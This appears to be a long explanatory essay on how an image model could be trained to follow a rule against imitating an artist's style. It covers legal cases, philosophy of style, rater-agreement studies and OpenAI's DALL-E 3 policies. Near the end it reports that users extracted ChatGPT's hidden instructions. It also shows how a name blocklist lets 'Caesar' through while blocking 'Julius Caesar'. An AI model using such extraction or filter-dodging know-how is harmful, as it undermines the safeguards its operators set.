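# Artistic style as a training target: specifying a norm that people can apply but cannot define

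## What does "do not imitate this style" ask of a model?

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, the prompt. Users often put an artist's name in the prompt because it is a quick way to ask for a whole style. Many artists object, and some developers have responded by telling their models not to imitate an artist's style. Most people feel they understand this instruction (the style norm). But nobody has written a definition of any artist's style that a program could check a picture against, so it isn't obvious what a developer should train a model to do.

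Suppose a user asks a model for "a fox waiting at a tram stop in the rain, in the style of" a living illustrator. She paints animals in city clothes, in flat gouache with thin violet outlines, and makes her living from picture books. There are at least four ways to interpret the norm here, and a response could satisfy some of them but not others.

On the name reading, the model must not act on the artist's name. It could ignore the name and draw the fox from the rest of the prompt. If the user then asks for flat gouache and thin violet outlines, the model may comply because the new request names no one, even if the result looks more like the illustrator's work than the first drawing did.

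Under the attribution reading, the model must not produce any picture that viewers would attribute to the illustrator, however the user phrased the request. This is probably the closest reading to what people ordinarily mean by "imitate", but it doesn't specify which viewers count, such as her editor or a passer-by, or how many of them would have to make the attribution.

Someone who cares mainly about the illustrator's income will want the substitution reading, under which the model must not produce pictures that people would use in place of hers. A publisher who generates twelve foxes for a picture book has perhaps replaced a commission, while a father who generates one for a birthday card probably hasn't, though his fox may be as recognisably in her style as the publisher's. A cheap, bland fox in no particular style might also lose her the commission.

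On the passing-off reading, the model must not let its work pass as the artist's, because imitation is wrong only when it deceives. The model may imitate her style perfectly if the work is honestly labeled, but even a clumsy imitation violates the instruction if it carries her signature.

### Style, subject and copying

A picture's subject is what it shows, here a fox, a tram stop and rain. Its style is roughly how it shows them, through line, colour, light, materials and the arrangement of the page. The division is rough because artists have favourite subjects. Many people recognise a Degas by the ballet dancers, and a pastel of a dancer may remind them of Degas even if the technique is nothing like his. It's hard to say whether the city clothes the illustrator draws belong to her subject or to her style.

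Copying a particular work is different from imitating a style. A program that reproduces the cypress, village and swirling sky of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, each in its place, has copied that painting. If it instead paints a tram stop in thick swirling strokes, viewers will still think of Van Gogh, even though the program has copied no painting. So a check for copies, which compares a new picture with old ones one at a time, can miss a picture that plainly imitates a style.

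### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network, which is to say a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In one common design, the diffusion model, developers start with an enormous collection of captioned pictures. They add random noise to a picture and have the network guess, from the noisy version and the caption, what noise they added. A number called the loss measures how wrong the guess was. In its simplest form it is

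L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise, xₜ is the picture at noise level t, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε̂ is the network's guess. Training adjusts the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the loss. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network guess the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a picture remains. The prompt steers every guess. (Other systems build the picture as a sequence of small pieces, and predict each piece from the prompt and the pieces already there.)

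The network stores what it learned about the illustrator in the same weights that it uses for gouache, foxes and rain, so an engineer can't look up a separate entry for her and delete it. If many captions in the training data paired her name with pictures full of violet outlines, then including her name in a prompt makes the network more likely to produce violet outlines. Including the words "violet outlines" has the same effect.

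The caption in numerical form, c, is an example of an embedding: a list of numbers by which a network represents a text or an image, so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and which images end up close together depends on how developers trained the network that produces the embeddings. A network whose training focused only on subjects may place two fox pictures close together no matter who painted them. A style score measures how close an image is to an artist's reference works. One way to compute it is to average the cosine similarity between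 the new fox and fifty of the illustrator's pictures.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "breaks the norm" and "doesn't". Most classifiers compute a score and use a threshold to turn it into a decision. A low threshold makes the system refuse things the norm allows (over-blocking), while a high one lets through things the norm forbids (under-blocking). When violations are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of innocent requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are violations. If its classifier catches 90 of the violations and flags 5 per cent of the innocent requests, it will refuse 585 requests, of which 495, about 85 per cent, were fine.

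A developer can run such a check on the prompt, before the image is generated, or on the image itself. In March 2025, Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* reported that ChatGPT mostly refused after most of the image had appeared on the screen, which suggests that many of the checks came at the end.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A user with a few dozen of the illustrator's pictures can fine-tune an open model to imitate her better, and a developer can fine-tune a model to refuse prompts that name her or to stop producing pictures that look like hers.

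### What developers want, write and train

A developer might want the illustrator to keep her clients, but write the rule as "decline requests for images in the style of a living artist". That rule applies to the father who wants a birthday card in her style, even though he takes no work from her. It doesn't apply to the publisher who asks for violet outlines without mentioning her.

Somebody has to turn the sentence into a training target before it can train a model. A training target is whatever training rewards or penalises, such as a label, a score, a loss or a judge's verdict. The developer might pay people to label a prompt as a violation when it contains a living artist's name, and the model would then learn about names. The label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wanted, and the two can differ. A model could match those labels perfectly and still do little for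 the illustrator, and the developer couldn't detect the problem from the training numbers.

Boundary cases, where competent people disagree or hesitate, cause particular trouble at this step. A yes-or-no label can't record a human editor's "well, sort of", so the model learns from the label as if the case were clear.

### Why the law supplies no definition

United States copyright law doesn't give developers a definition of style they can use. Copyright protects particular works, such as a painting or a novel. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to ideas, processes and concepts, and courts have generally treated style as one of these. In *Tangle v. Aritzia* (2023), a federal court in California held that style, "no matter how creative, is an idea".

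Many artists asked the U.S. Copyright Office for protection against imitation of their style. The Office responded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), a report mainly about realistic digital replicas of people's voices and faces. It called the artists' concerns serious but recommended against including style in a federal law on replicas, partly because other laws may already work against unfair or deceptive copying of a style, and partly because later creators should be free to build on the styles of earlier ones. The Office added that the elements of an artist's style are usually hard to define separately from a particular work, and cited *Patry on Copyright*, a treatise according to which the scope of a right in style would be "difficult, if not impossible, to determine". A court enforcing such a right would need the same definition of style that a training target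 needs.

Benjamin Sobel, a scholar whom the Office cites, disagrees. He argues that copyright does sometimes cover part of what people mean by style, and that courts in certain kinds of case already protect interests that span several works. The Office acknowledged that copyright may still apply when an imitation also takes protected elements of a particular picture, and said it might revisit its conclusion if other laws prove inadequate.

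Those other laws mostly follow the passing-off reading. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits passing off one's goods as somebody else's. Rights of publicity, which vary by state, sometimes cover a manner of performing. A federal court in Texas has recognised "performing style" as part of a person's protected persona, while one in New York refused to. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other visual artists accuse Midjourney of false endorsement and of copying their trade dress (the overall look by which buyers recognise a maker). The judge let those claims proceed because the likelihood of confusing consumers was a question for a later stage, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the hearing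 for that stage on February 17, 2027.

In 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office moved some way towards the substitution reading. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* is about whether fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, covers copying works to train a model. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the copied work. Meta and others argued that this factor covers only substitutes for the specific work. The Office conceded that it was in "uncharted territory" but found the statute's wording broad enough to include market dilution. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, human authors whose books were in the training data will probably sell fewer, even though no new book copies an old one. The Office thought stylistic imitation could do the same kind of damage, even when the output isn't substantially similar to any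 single work.

This theory bears on whether the training was lawful. The harm it describes comes from a very large number of outputs taken together, and one picture of a fox adds very little to it. So even if courts adopt the theory, a model couldn't use it to decide which pictures to refuse.

Courts might not adopt the Office's dilution theory. The report is a pre-publication version, and President Trump dismissed the head of the Office the day after its release, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *US Copyright Office Issues Report Addressing Use of Copyrighted Material* (2025) recounts. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* compares the opinions of two federal judges who then disagreed about dilution in cases about books. The judge in the Anthropic case compared the authors' worry to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would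 produce an explosion of competing works. The judge in the Meta case thought dilution was the real harm, though the authors had put no evidence of it in the record.

Two decisions from 2026 give an idea of what courts are comfortable comparing. In May a federal judge in California allowed Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to pursue the makers of Hailuo AI, a program that the studios accuse of generating near-perfect likenesses of their characters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). In July a federal judge in New York dismissed, for now, the claims of the freelance artist Robert Santora, who had accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to derive new book covers from his. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* describes what Santora thought Hachette had taken: an overall "look and feel", including the author's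 name in large sans-serif type. Santora hadn't shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, as Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reported. (Hachette says its in-house designers made them, Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) notes, so AI may have had nothing to do with it.)

A more direct test may come from EVOX Productions' suit against Stability AI and others over about 104,000 car photographs. In October 2026 Stability asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that EVOX wants to own a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) gives the hearing date as January 11, 2027.

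### Should styles be free to imitate?

Artists have always had imitators, but now they object to the speed and volume of imitation. Human imitators needed years of practice and had to paint each picture, which limited the damage. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that models instantly produce "facsimiles" of a lifetime's work. An anonymous artist wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation, so artists were competing with "a distorted version of themselves". Another commenter, Boni Alimagno, pointed out that looking at works one by one misses what artists sell, which is whatever recurs across all of them. If people can get that style for free, a young illustrator has less reason to spend ten years developing it.

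Opponents of protecting style argue that art is passed on through styles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that restricting something as "elusive" as a style would undermine the cultural progress copyright exists to serve. Google argued that a law protecting style would impoverish the public domain from which all artists draw. Another worry is who would own a style. Romance covers share dramatic lighting, striking couples and flowing fabrics, and whoever was given a right in that look would have mostly inherited it from earlier artists. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls market dilution a fringe theory on which "too much creative work is bad".

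The two sides disagree less about deception than about honest imitation in bulk. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, told the Office that style is far too abstract to protect, but she also wrote that image generators can attach artists' names to works the artists never made, and that trademark and publicity law could deal with this. The argument for keeping styles free for anyone to use depends very little on being allowed to pass a picture off as McKernan's. The dispute over bulk imitation depends largely on whether a practice that was harmless at human speed stays harmless at machine speed. We can't settle that from the experience of human imitators, because they never worked that fast.

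The case for free styles is also weaker against a company's policy than against a law, because people can still draw violet outlines themselves if one model declines to. But it keeps some force, because a refusal built into a widely used tool works somewhat like a law that no legislature voted on. Adobe has proposed a legal compromise that would let artists sue people who intentionally imitate their personal style with AI tools for commercial gain. This would apply to the publisher but not the father. Applying it requires knowing what the user intends and what happens to the picture afterwards, which is information a model usually doesn't have.

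### Six test requests

Any way of training the norm into a model has to do something with each of these.

- (A) The prompt names a living illustrator, as in the fox at the tram stop.
- (B) The prompt describes the same illustrator's traits (flat gouache, thin violet outlines, animals in city clothes) and leaves out the name.
- (C) The prompt names a studio or a movement: "as a Studio Ghibli still", "as an Impressionist painting".
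- (D) The user uploads eight of the illustrator's pictures and types "more like these".
- (E) The user asks for "a fox at a tram stop, children's book illustration", mentions nobody, and the output resembles the illustrator's work anyway.
- (F) The request is for a parody, or for an example to use in a drawing class, or it comes from the illustrator herself, who wants a background for her next book.

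The four readings give these answers:

| Request | Name | Attribution | Substitution | Passing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Illustrator named | Forbids | Forbids if the likeness is good | Depends on the use | Allows with an honest label |
| B. Traits only | Allows | Forbids if the likeness is good | Depends on the use | Allows with an honest label |
| C. Studio or movement | Unclear for a studio, allows a movement | Unclear for a studio, allows a movement | May forbid a studio, allows a movement | Allows with an honest label |
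| D. Uploaded pictures | Allows | Forbids if the likeness is good | Depends on the use | Allows with an honest label |
| E. Accidental likeness | Allows | Forbids | Depends on the use | Allows unless someone claims it is hers |
| F. Parody, teaching, the artist | Forbids if the name appears | Forbids if the likeness is good | Mostly allows | Allows |

Requests A and B can produce the same picture, and they differ only under the name reading. According to The Next Web (2026), ChatGPT now distinguishes between them for prose, declining to copy a named writer's "exact style" and offering broad craft traits instead. Request C is difficult because it is unclear what counts as an artist. In 2025 OpenAI told Axios that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". The U.S. Copyright Office thought the flood of Ghibli-style images that followed could undermine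 the studio's licensing.

D gives the model far more information than an artist's name would, but a rule about names doesn't cover it. In E the user has done nothing wrong and the prompt contains no clue to the imitation, so only a check on the finished picture could catch it. In F the picture contains no clue to who asked for it, because the illustrator and a rival may get the same fox, and the prompt is poor evidence of who typed it.

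## How do people recognise a style they cannot define, and how far do they agree?

If viewers reliably agreed about which pictures they would attribute to the illustrator, a developer who adopts the attribution reading could ask them instead of defining her style. So it matters how people recognise a style and how often two people agree.

### Applying a word without a definition

Anyone with normal eyesight can check that a painting is mostly pale blue, but seeing that it is delicate or lacks balance takes taste, as the British philosopher Frank Sibley called it in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). By taste he meant an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes.

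1. A delicate vase is delicate because of features that anyone can see, such as its pale colour and gentle curve.
2. Some features typically go with delicacy, but a vase can have all of them and turn out insipid. The very colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another.
3. So no description in plain terms, however full, obliges anyone to agree that the vase is delicate.
4. Finer names for shades and curves wouldn't help, because the delicacy depends on how these particular features combine in this particular object.

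Sibley thought "delicate" differs even from other loose words because no set of plain features is ever enough to show that something is delicate. Nobody can list exactly what makes a person lazy, but enough unfinished work shows that someone is. A contract can fail for an open-ended list of reasons, such as fraud or duress, but an offer and an acceptance are enough once we know that none of them applies. He did allow that plain features can rule a taste word out. For example, a picture made only of pale blue and pale grey bars can't be garish.

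If style works the same way, a developer can list conditions that rule out the illustrator's style (an ordinary photograph of a tram isn't in it) but none that guarantee it. These exclusions are still useful because they help avoid blocking innocent requests. Sibley also imagined a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from careful observation. The man often says the right thing, but a slight change in the object can make him wrong at any time. A classifier trained on other people's labels may be in much the same position.

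It isn't certain that style works this way. The encyclopedia entry *Sibley, Frank (1923–1996)* calls the claim about conditions his most controversial, and "in the manner of Degas" may be easier to apply than "delicate". Sibley remarked that a failure and a success in the manner of Degas may have more visible features in common than either has with a successful Fragonard. He meant this as evidence that likeness in line and colour doesn't guarantee grace, but it also suggests that line and colour largely determine whose manner a picture is in, whether or not the picture is good. A developer may not need a machine with taste, because the attribution reading also covers graceless imitations, as long as people recognise them.

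Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance is more encouraging to anyone who wants to list a style's features. It is hard to find one feature that all board games, card games and ball games share. Some have winners, some need skill and some are played alone. Their features overlap as those of relatives do, and people still use the word "game" without trouble. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, connects this idea with experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s. Rosch concluded that many everyday categories centre on a best example, with other members less and less similar to it. Vokey and Tangen, in *Learning an Artist's Style*, treat judgments of style as a case of family resemblance.

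Suppose the illustrator gives her foxes violet outlines but not her owls, and has published one black-and-white book in which the animals wear no clothes. Requiring every trait on a checklist would exclude the owls, while accepting any single trait would include anyone's gouache paintings. Weighting the traits and adding them up would probably work better, though Sibley would say that the total still can't guarantee that a picture is in her style.

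Somebody also has to decide which traits go on the list. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *The Status of Style* (1975) that an artist's subject is part of her style. Partly for this reason, he rejected the common view that style is a choice between ways of showing the same thing, and denied that it depends on the artist choosing consciously among alternatives. If he was right, the city clothes may belong on the list, and the developer can't complete it by asking the illustrator, who may be unaware of many of the traits that make her work recognisable.

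Goodman added that some differences in ways of painting aren't differences in style. Suppose an illustrator's published pictures all have a faint grey cast because she uses an old scanner. People could reliably identify her pictures by the cast, but a rival who left it out could still be imitating her style.

### Cases nobody thought of

Even a good list covers only the cases its author had in mind. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the gaps that remain. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts decide whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a cat that later grows to a gigantic size, so that it is unclear whether it is still a cat. He distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, which a more accurate rule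 can remove. For example, we could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Nobody can remove open texture in advance, because nobody can foresee which doubtful cases will arise.

A developer can likewise remove some of the vagueness in "too similar" by choosing a threshold for a style score. But suppose the illustrator has only painted still pictures, and a user asks a video model to make a fox walk as one of her foxes would. Nothing people have meant by "her style" so far determines how the fox should walk.

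Shapiro and Roberts note that open texture can become evident when an assumption fails. The word "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg always carried the child too. Something similar has happened to "imitate". When only people imitated, the imitator had usually looked at the artist's work and decided to follow it. Now a user who names no artist can receive a close likeness of an artist's work, even though nobody decided to imitate it.

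People can settle such cases as they come up, sometimes without a definition. Waismann seems to have thought that only definitions draw boundaries, which *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* describes as a mistake. A developer who can't define a style's boundary might still be able to show pictures on either side of it.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a related argument in 1958 about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether roller skates or a toy car count. Hart reasoned that people could not communicate rules unless general words had standard instances that nobody doubts. Other cases share only some features with the standard ones. A rule therefore has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

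In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer recounts Lon Fuller's objection that the wording of a rule never settles a case by itself. Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that anyone who wanted a quiet and safe park meant to keep it out.

An illustrator who asks for a background for her next book is the style norm's equivalent of Fuller's truck. The picture she gets will be as clearly in her style as any picture could be, but none of the usual reasons for the norm applies to it. The developer can expect some clear cases to train on if Hart is right, but can't identify them by likeness alone if Fuller is also right.

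### What students and pigeons learn from examples

The philosophers agree that people pick up such concepts largely from examples, and psychologists have measured how quickly. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed 120 students six landscapes or skyscapes by each of twelve mostly unfamiliar painters. Each picture appeared for three seconds with the painter's surname underneath. For half of the painters, the six pictures came in a row, and for the other half they were mixed with pictures by others. The students then saw new pictures by the same painters and had to pick the right name from a list.

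On the first twelve test pictures, the students named the painter correctly 61 per cent of the time if they had studied that painter's work mixed with others', and 35 per cent if they had studied it one picture after another. Guessing would have given about 8 per cent. The students therefore learned something about a painter's style from eighteen seconds with the work and no explanation of what to look for, though they still missed about four pictures in ten under the better method.

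A second experiment was closer to what the style norm requires. The experimenters showed 80 students new pictures by the studied painters, along with pictures by other artists chosen because they looked similar, and asked only whether each was by a painter they had studied. The students accepted 77 per cent of the genuine pictures after mixed study and 67 per cent after study in rows, and they accepted significantly fewer of the look-alikes.

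Kornell and Bjork suggest that mixing may help because it brings out the differences between painters. If so, a person learns the illustrator's style partly by looking at the work of similar illustrators, and a set of examples that contains only her own work leaves out useful comparisons. People who have learned a style may also misjudge what helped them learn it. In the first experiment, 78 per cent of the students did better with mixed study, but 78 per cent also said that study in rows had been at least as good.

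Animals can also sort pictures by style. Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, trained pigeons to respond to paintings by one artist and not the other. According to Vokey and Tangen, the birds saw ten paintings by each artist until 90 per cent of their responses were right twice in a row, which took 6 to 22 rounds. They could still tell the paintings apart when the experimenters removed the colour or blurred the edges, and somewhat less well when the pictures were upside down. They also sorted Monets and Picassos they had never seen. *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013) reports the same ability in honeybees.

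Vokey and Tangen then replaced the pigeons with a very simple program. It found the main patterns in how pixels varied together across the training pictures, described each picture by how much of each pattern it contained, and drew a flat boundary between the Monets and the Picassos. About eight patterns were enough to reproduce the pigeons' results. The program contained no concept of Cubism and no list of a Picasso's features that a person could write down and check.

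This result supports only limited conclusions, because Monet and the Cubist Picasso have very different styles. The pigeons also treated Braque, another Cubist, much as they had learned to treat Picasso. That is impressive learning, but a filter that did the same would block too much, because a norm about one artist must not restrict other artists with similar styles.

### How often two people agree

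Learning to sort pictures is one thing, and sorting them as other people do is another. Researchers often measure agreement with a number called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If judges choose between two answers and give each equally often, chance alone produces 50 per cent agreement. Judges who agree 79 per cent of the time then have a κ of 0.58, and judges who agree 55 per cent of the time have a κ of only 0.10.

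In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in writing and 516 general readers with a college education. Each judge saw a human passage beside an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The MFA readers agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.58) and the general readers hardly at all (κ = 0.10).

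When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations. Their odds ratio was 0.16, where 1 means no preference and lower values mean a preference for the human versions. General readers had no clear preference (1.06). After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the machine's versions, with a predicted probability of choosing them of 74 per cent for trained readers and 80 per cent for general readers. Agreement among general readers rose to 0.26, which is still low, while agreement among trained readers stayed about the same (0.54).

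These models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the weak results of the prompted ones. The gap between the two groups of readers matters more for the norm. A developer who adopts the attribution reading has to decide which readers' judgments count, and for the prompted imitations that decision would have changed the answer. A larger group of general readers wouldn't have helped, because even their average verdict was close to chance.

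Trained people don't agree perfectly about pictures either. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) asked six art historians on their team to name the style of 50 works. The historians' agreement with each other was κ = 0.52, and their agreement with the labels in WikiArt, a large online collection, averaged 0.55. They remarked that two of the styles, Romanticism and Realism, aren't clearly separate. The sample may have been harder than usual, because the researchers chose three in every ten works from those a model had got wrong. But the historians were judging period styles, which textbooks describe at length, unlike the style of the fox illustrator.

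Agreement among people without art training looks weaker, though the evidence is thin. In a pilot study reported in *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two members of the project team scored 50 pictures that a program had redrawn in a new style. The correlation between their scores was 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and with so few pictures the true correlation could be zero. In the main collection of 878 ratings, only one person rated each picture, so we cannot tell how often a second person would have agreed. Testing a program against those ratings therefore compares it with one person's opinion of each picture.

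In *Personalized Image Generation from an Author Writing Style* (2025), raters judged whether generated pictures captured a writer's style. Pairs of raters differed by an average of 0.735 points on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two people who both avoid the ends of the scale will never be far apart. When asked which of three pictures captured the author best, pairs made the same choice 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent expected by chance.

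The tasks are too different for a ranking of these numbers to mean much. We also can't tell from the numbers where the disagreement lies. A κ of about 0.5 could come from judges who are unanimous about the easy pictures and split over the hard ones, as Hart's account of core and penumbra suggests, or from judges who are a little unsure about everything. A developer would need several ratings of each picture to find out which, and should care about the answer because a core of pictures that judges agree on is the easiest part to train on.

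### How experts came to accept false Vermeers

Experts can agree and still be wrong. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, announced the discovery of a Vermeer masterpiece, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it. It was a forgery by Han van Meegeren, a living Dutch painter. He later sold several more "Vermeers", one of which reached Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed to forgery, and painted another picture in Vermeer's style under supervision to support his story.

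Many people who look at the forged Vermeers now wonder how anyone could have believed in them. Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that each forgery the experts accepted joined the pictures they used for comparison, which made the next forgery look more like a Vermeer. Once the experts knew who had painted the forgeries and grouped them separately, the differences from real Vermeers became much easier to see.

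Kornell and Bjork may have observed the same process on a small scale. In their test with look-alikes, students received no feedback and became less accurate as the test went on. Kornell and Bjork thought this was probably because students who wrongly accepted a picture then adjusted their idea of the painter's style to fit it.

A developer who collects reference works by searching for Kelly McKernan's name could easily include AI imitations, like the one an artist reported to the U.S. Copyright Office. The system would then learn features of the imitations as part of McKernan's style.

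### "Like hers" and "too much like hers"

Almost all of this evidence is about resemblance. Applying the style norm also requires judging how much resemblance is acceptable, and people who agree about resemblance can disagree about that. Suppose two editors rank ten foxes in the same order, from most to least like the illustrator's work, but one objects to the top three and the other to the top seven. They give opposite verdicts on four of the ten foxes, and their κ for "too close" is only about 0.31.

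Readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study compared two passages, so they never had to say whether either was too close to the author. Other surveys measure neither judgment. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) reports that non-experts mistook AI pictures for human work in fewer than 30 per cent of cases, but a viewer can know that a machine made a picture and still recognise whose style it imitates.

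Most of the evidence on what people find acceptable is indirect. *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) draws on interviews with 20 art practitioners. Five thought that AI offers artists inspiration when it combines existing styles, while six thought that it only assembles patches of other people's work mechanically. They disagree about what the machine is doing but may agree about what any picture looks like, so showing them more pictures might not bring their views closer.

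People's interests also affect their judgements. Lima and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, ran an AI art competition and surveyed 432 laypeople. The participants were most inclined to give authorship and copyright to the people who used the model and to the artists whose work had trained it. They also rated their own entries more favourably for quality, creativity and effort, particularly when money depended on the ratings. The study didn't cover imitation of a single artist. But if people favour their own pictures in this way, the publisher who generated twelve foxes is probably a poor judge of whether they are too close to the illustrator's, and the illustrator may well be biased in the other direction.

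*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) proposes a threshold for copying based on how similar real artists already are to one another. Artists learn from each other and often have similar styles, so the paper suggests that it may be unfair to accuse a model of copying an artist if another real artist's work resembles hers at least as closely as the model's does.

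This gives a developer something to measure, but it treats artists unequally. An illustrator with a very unusual style has no colleagues who work in a similar one, so even a weak imitation may break the rule. Someone who paints romance covers has hundreds, so the rule gives them almost no protection. It also assumes that the ways human artists have imitated each other so far were acceptable, which is one of the points in dispute.

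### Collecting examples for training

A well-published illustrator's work offers plenty of examples of her style, and her closest colleagues' pictures can serve as examples of what falls outside it. Some cases should be clear. Few people would hesitate to accept a drawing of a fox that shows all her habits, or to reject an ordinary photograph of a tram, so a developer can use such cases without much argument.

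In borderline cases, the way the developer asks will affect the answers. A single question, "does this imitate her?", leaves raters to decide whether they are judging likeness or fairness. It would be better to ask separately how close the picture is to her style and whether that is too close for a stated use, because a birthday card and a picture book may deserve different answers. The developer should also keep the individual votes, so that a fox that three out of five editors would attribute to her doesn't get the same label as one that all five recognised.

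## Can a written rule about names draw the line?

A developer can avoid the slow work of collecting editors' votes on pictures by writing a rule about the prompt instead. People disagree about whether a picture of a fox is in the illustrator's style, but hardly ever about whether a prompt contains her name. OpenAI and Adobe have both written such rules, and OpenAI has changed its rule several times since 2023.

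### The DALL-E 3 rule

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3 as part of ChatGPT in October 2023. OpenAI acknowledged in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document about the system's risks and safeguards, that the model could produce images resembling some artists' work when a prompt named them, and that this worried artists. It therefore made the system refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and added a blocklist of living artists' names that it would update as needed.

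The refusal and the blocklist don't cover the same requests. A user who describes flat gouache and violet outlines because he wants the illustrator's look is asking for an image in the style of a living artist, even if he doesn't name her. The blocklist won't block that request, because it only checks prompts for listed names.

A written rule about names may not even catch the right names. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* describes how Microsoft's Bing Image Creator blocked prompts for "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" and drew the same Romans. The article doesn't explain the cause, but a filter that blocks a list of full names would produce this result. If our illustrator were called Rose Field, such a filter would block "a rose field at dusk" and accept "in the style of R. Field".

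OpenAI also restricted pictures of public figures and tested the restriction. It first used 500 artificial prompts that requested public figures. With an early version of DALL-E 3, 2.5 per cent of the images contained one, and with the released version none did. A harder test used 500 prompts from OpenAI's user trial that were likely to produce public figures but asked for them less explicitly. About 0.7 per cent of these prompts produced one, and the system refused roughly 63 per cent. A classifier that checked the finished picture provided part of the protection. OpenAI described no such check for artists' styles and gave no test results for them.

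### Asking for the look without the name

ChatGPT worked from a set of written instructions that users couldn't normally see. In *Now add a walrus* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison discussed a copy that another user, Dustin Miller, had extracted from the chatbot. Willison had got ChatGPT to repeat the instructions to him as well, and thought it very unlikely that the model had made them up. On artists, the procedure went roughly like this:

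1. If the artist's last work is more than 100 years old, ChatGPT may use the name. Van Gogh and Klimt are the examples.
2. If the last work is more recent, as with Picasso and Kahlo, ChatGPT may not use the name. If asked, it should reply that it can't reference this artist, without mentioning the policy.
3. ChatGPT then writes the prompt another way. It replaces the name with three adjectives that capture key aspects of the style, adds a movement or era, and mentions the artist's main medium.

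A separate clause covered any named creative professional or studio. ChatGPT had to replace the name with a description of the style, or delete the name if it couldn't identify the person or studio.

The 100-year cut-off covers many dead artists as well as living ones, including Kahlo, who died in 1954, and Picasso, who died in 1973. The cut-off date also moves forward each year. Claude Monet died in December 1926, so the rule covered him in 2023 but would have stopped covering him around the end of 2026. ChatGPT later described a fixed cut-off of 1912 to a comics journalist, according to Bleeding Cool's *ChatGPT Won't Copy Artist Styles Including Jim Lee & Frank Frazetta*. Klimt, who painted until 1918, was acceptable under the 100-year cut-off but not under the 1912 one.

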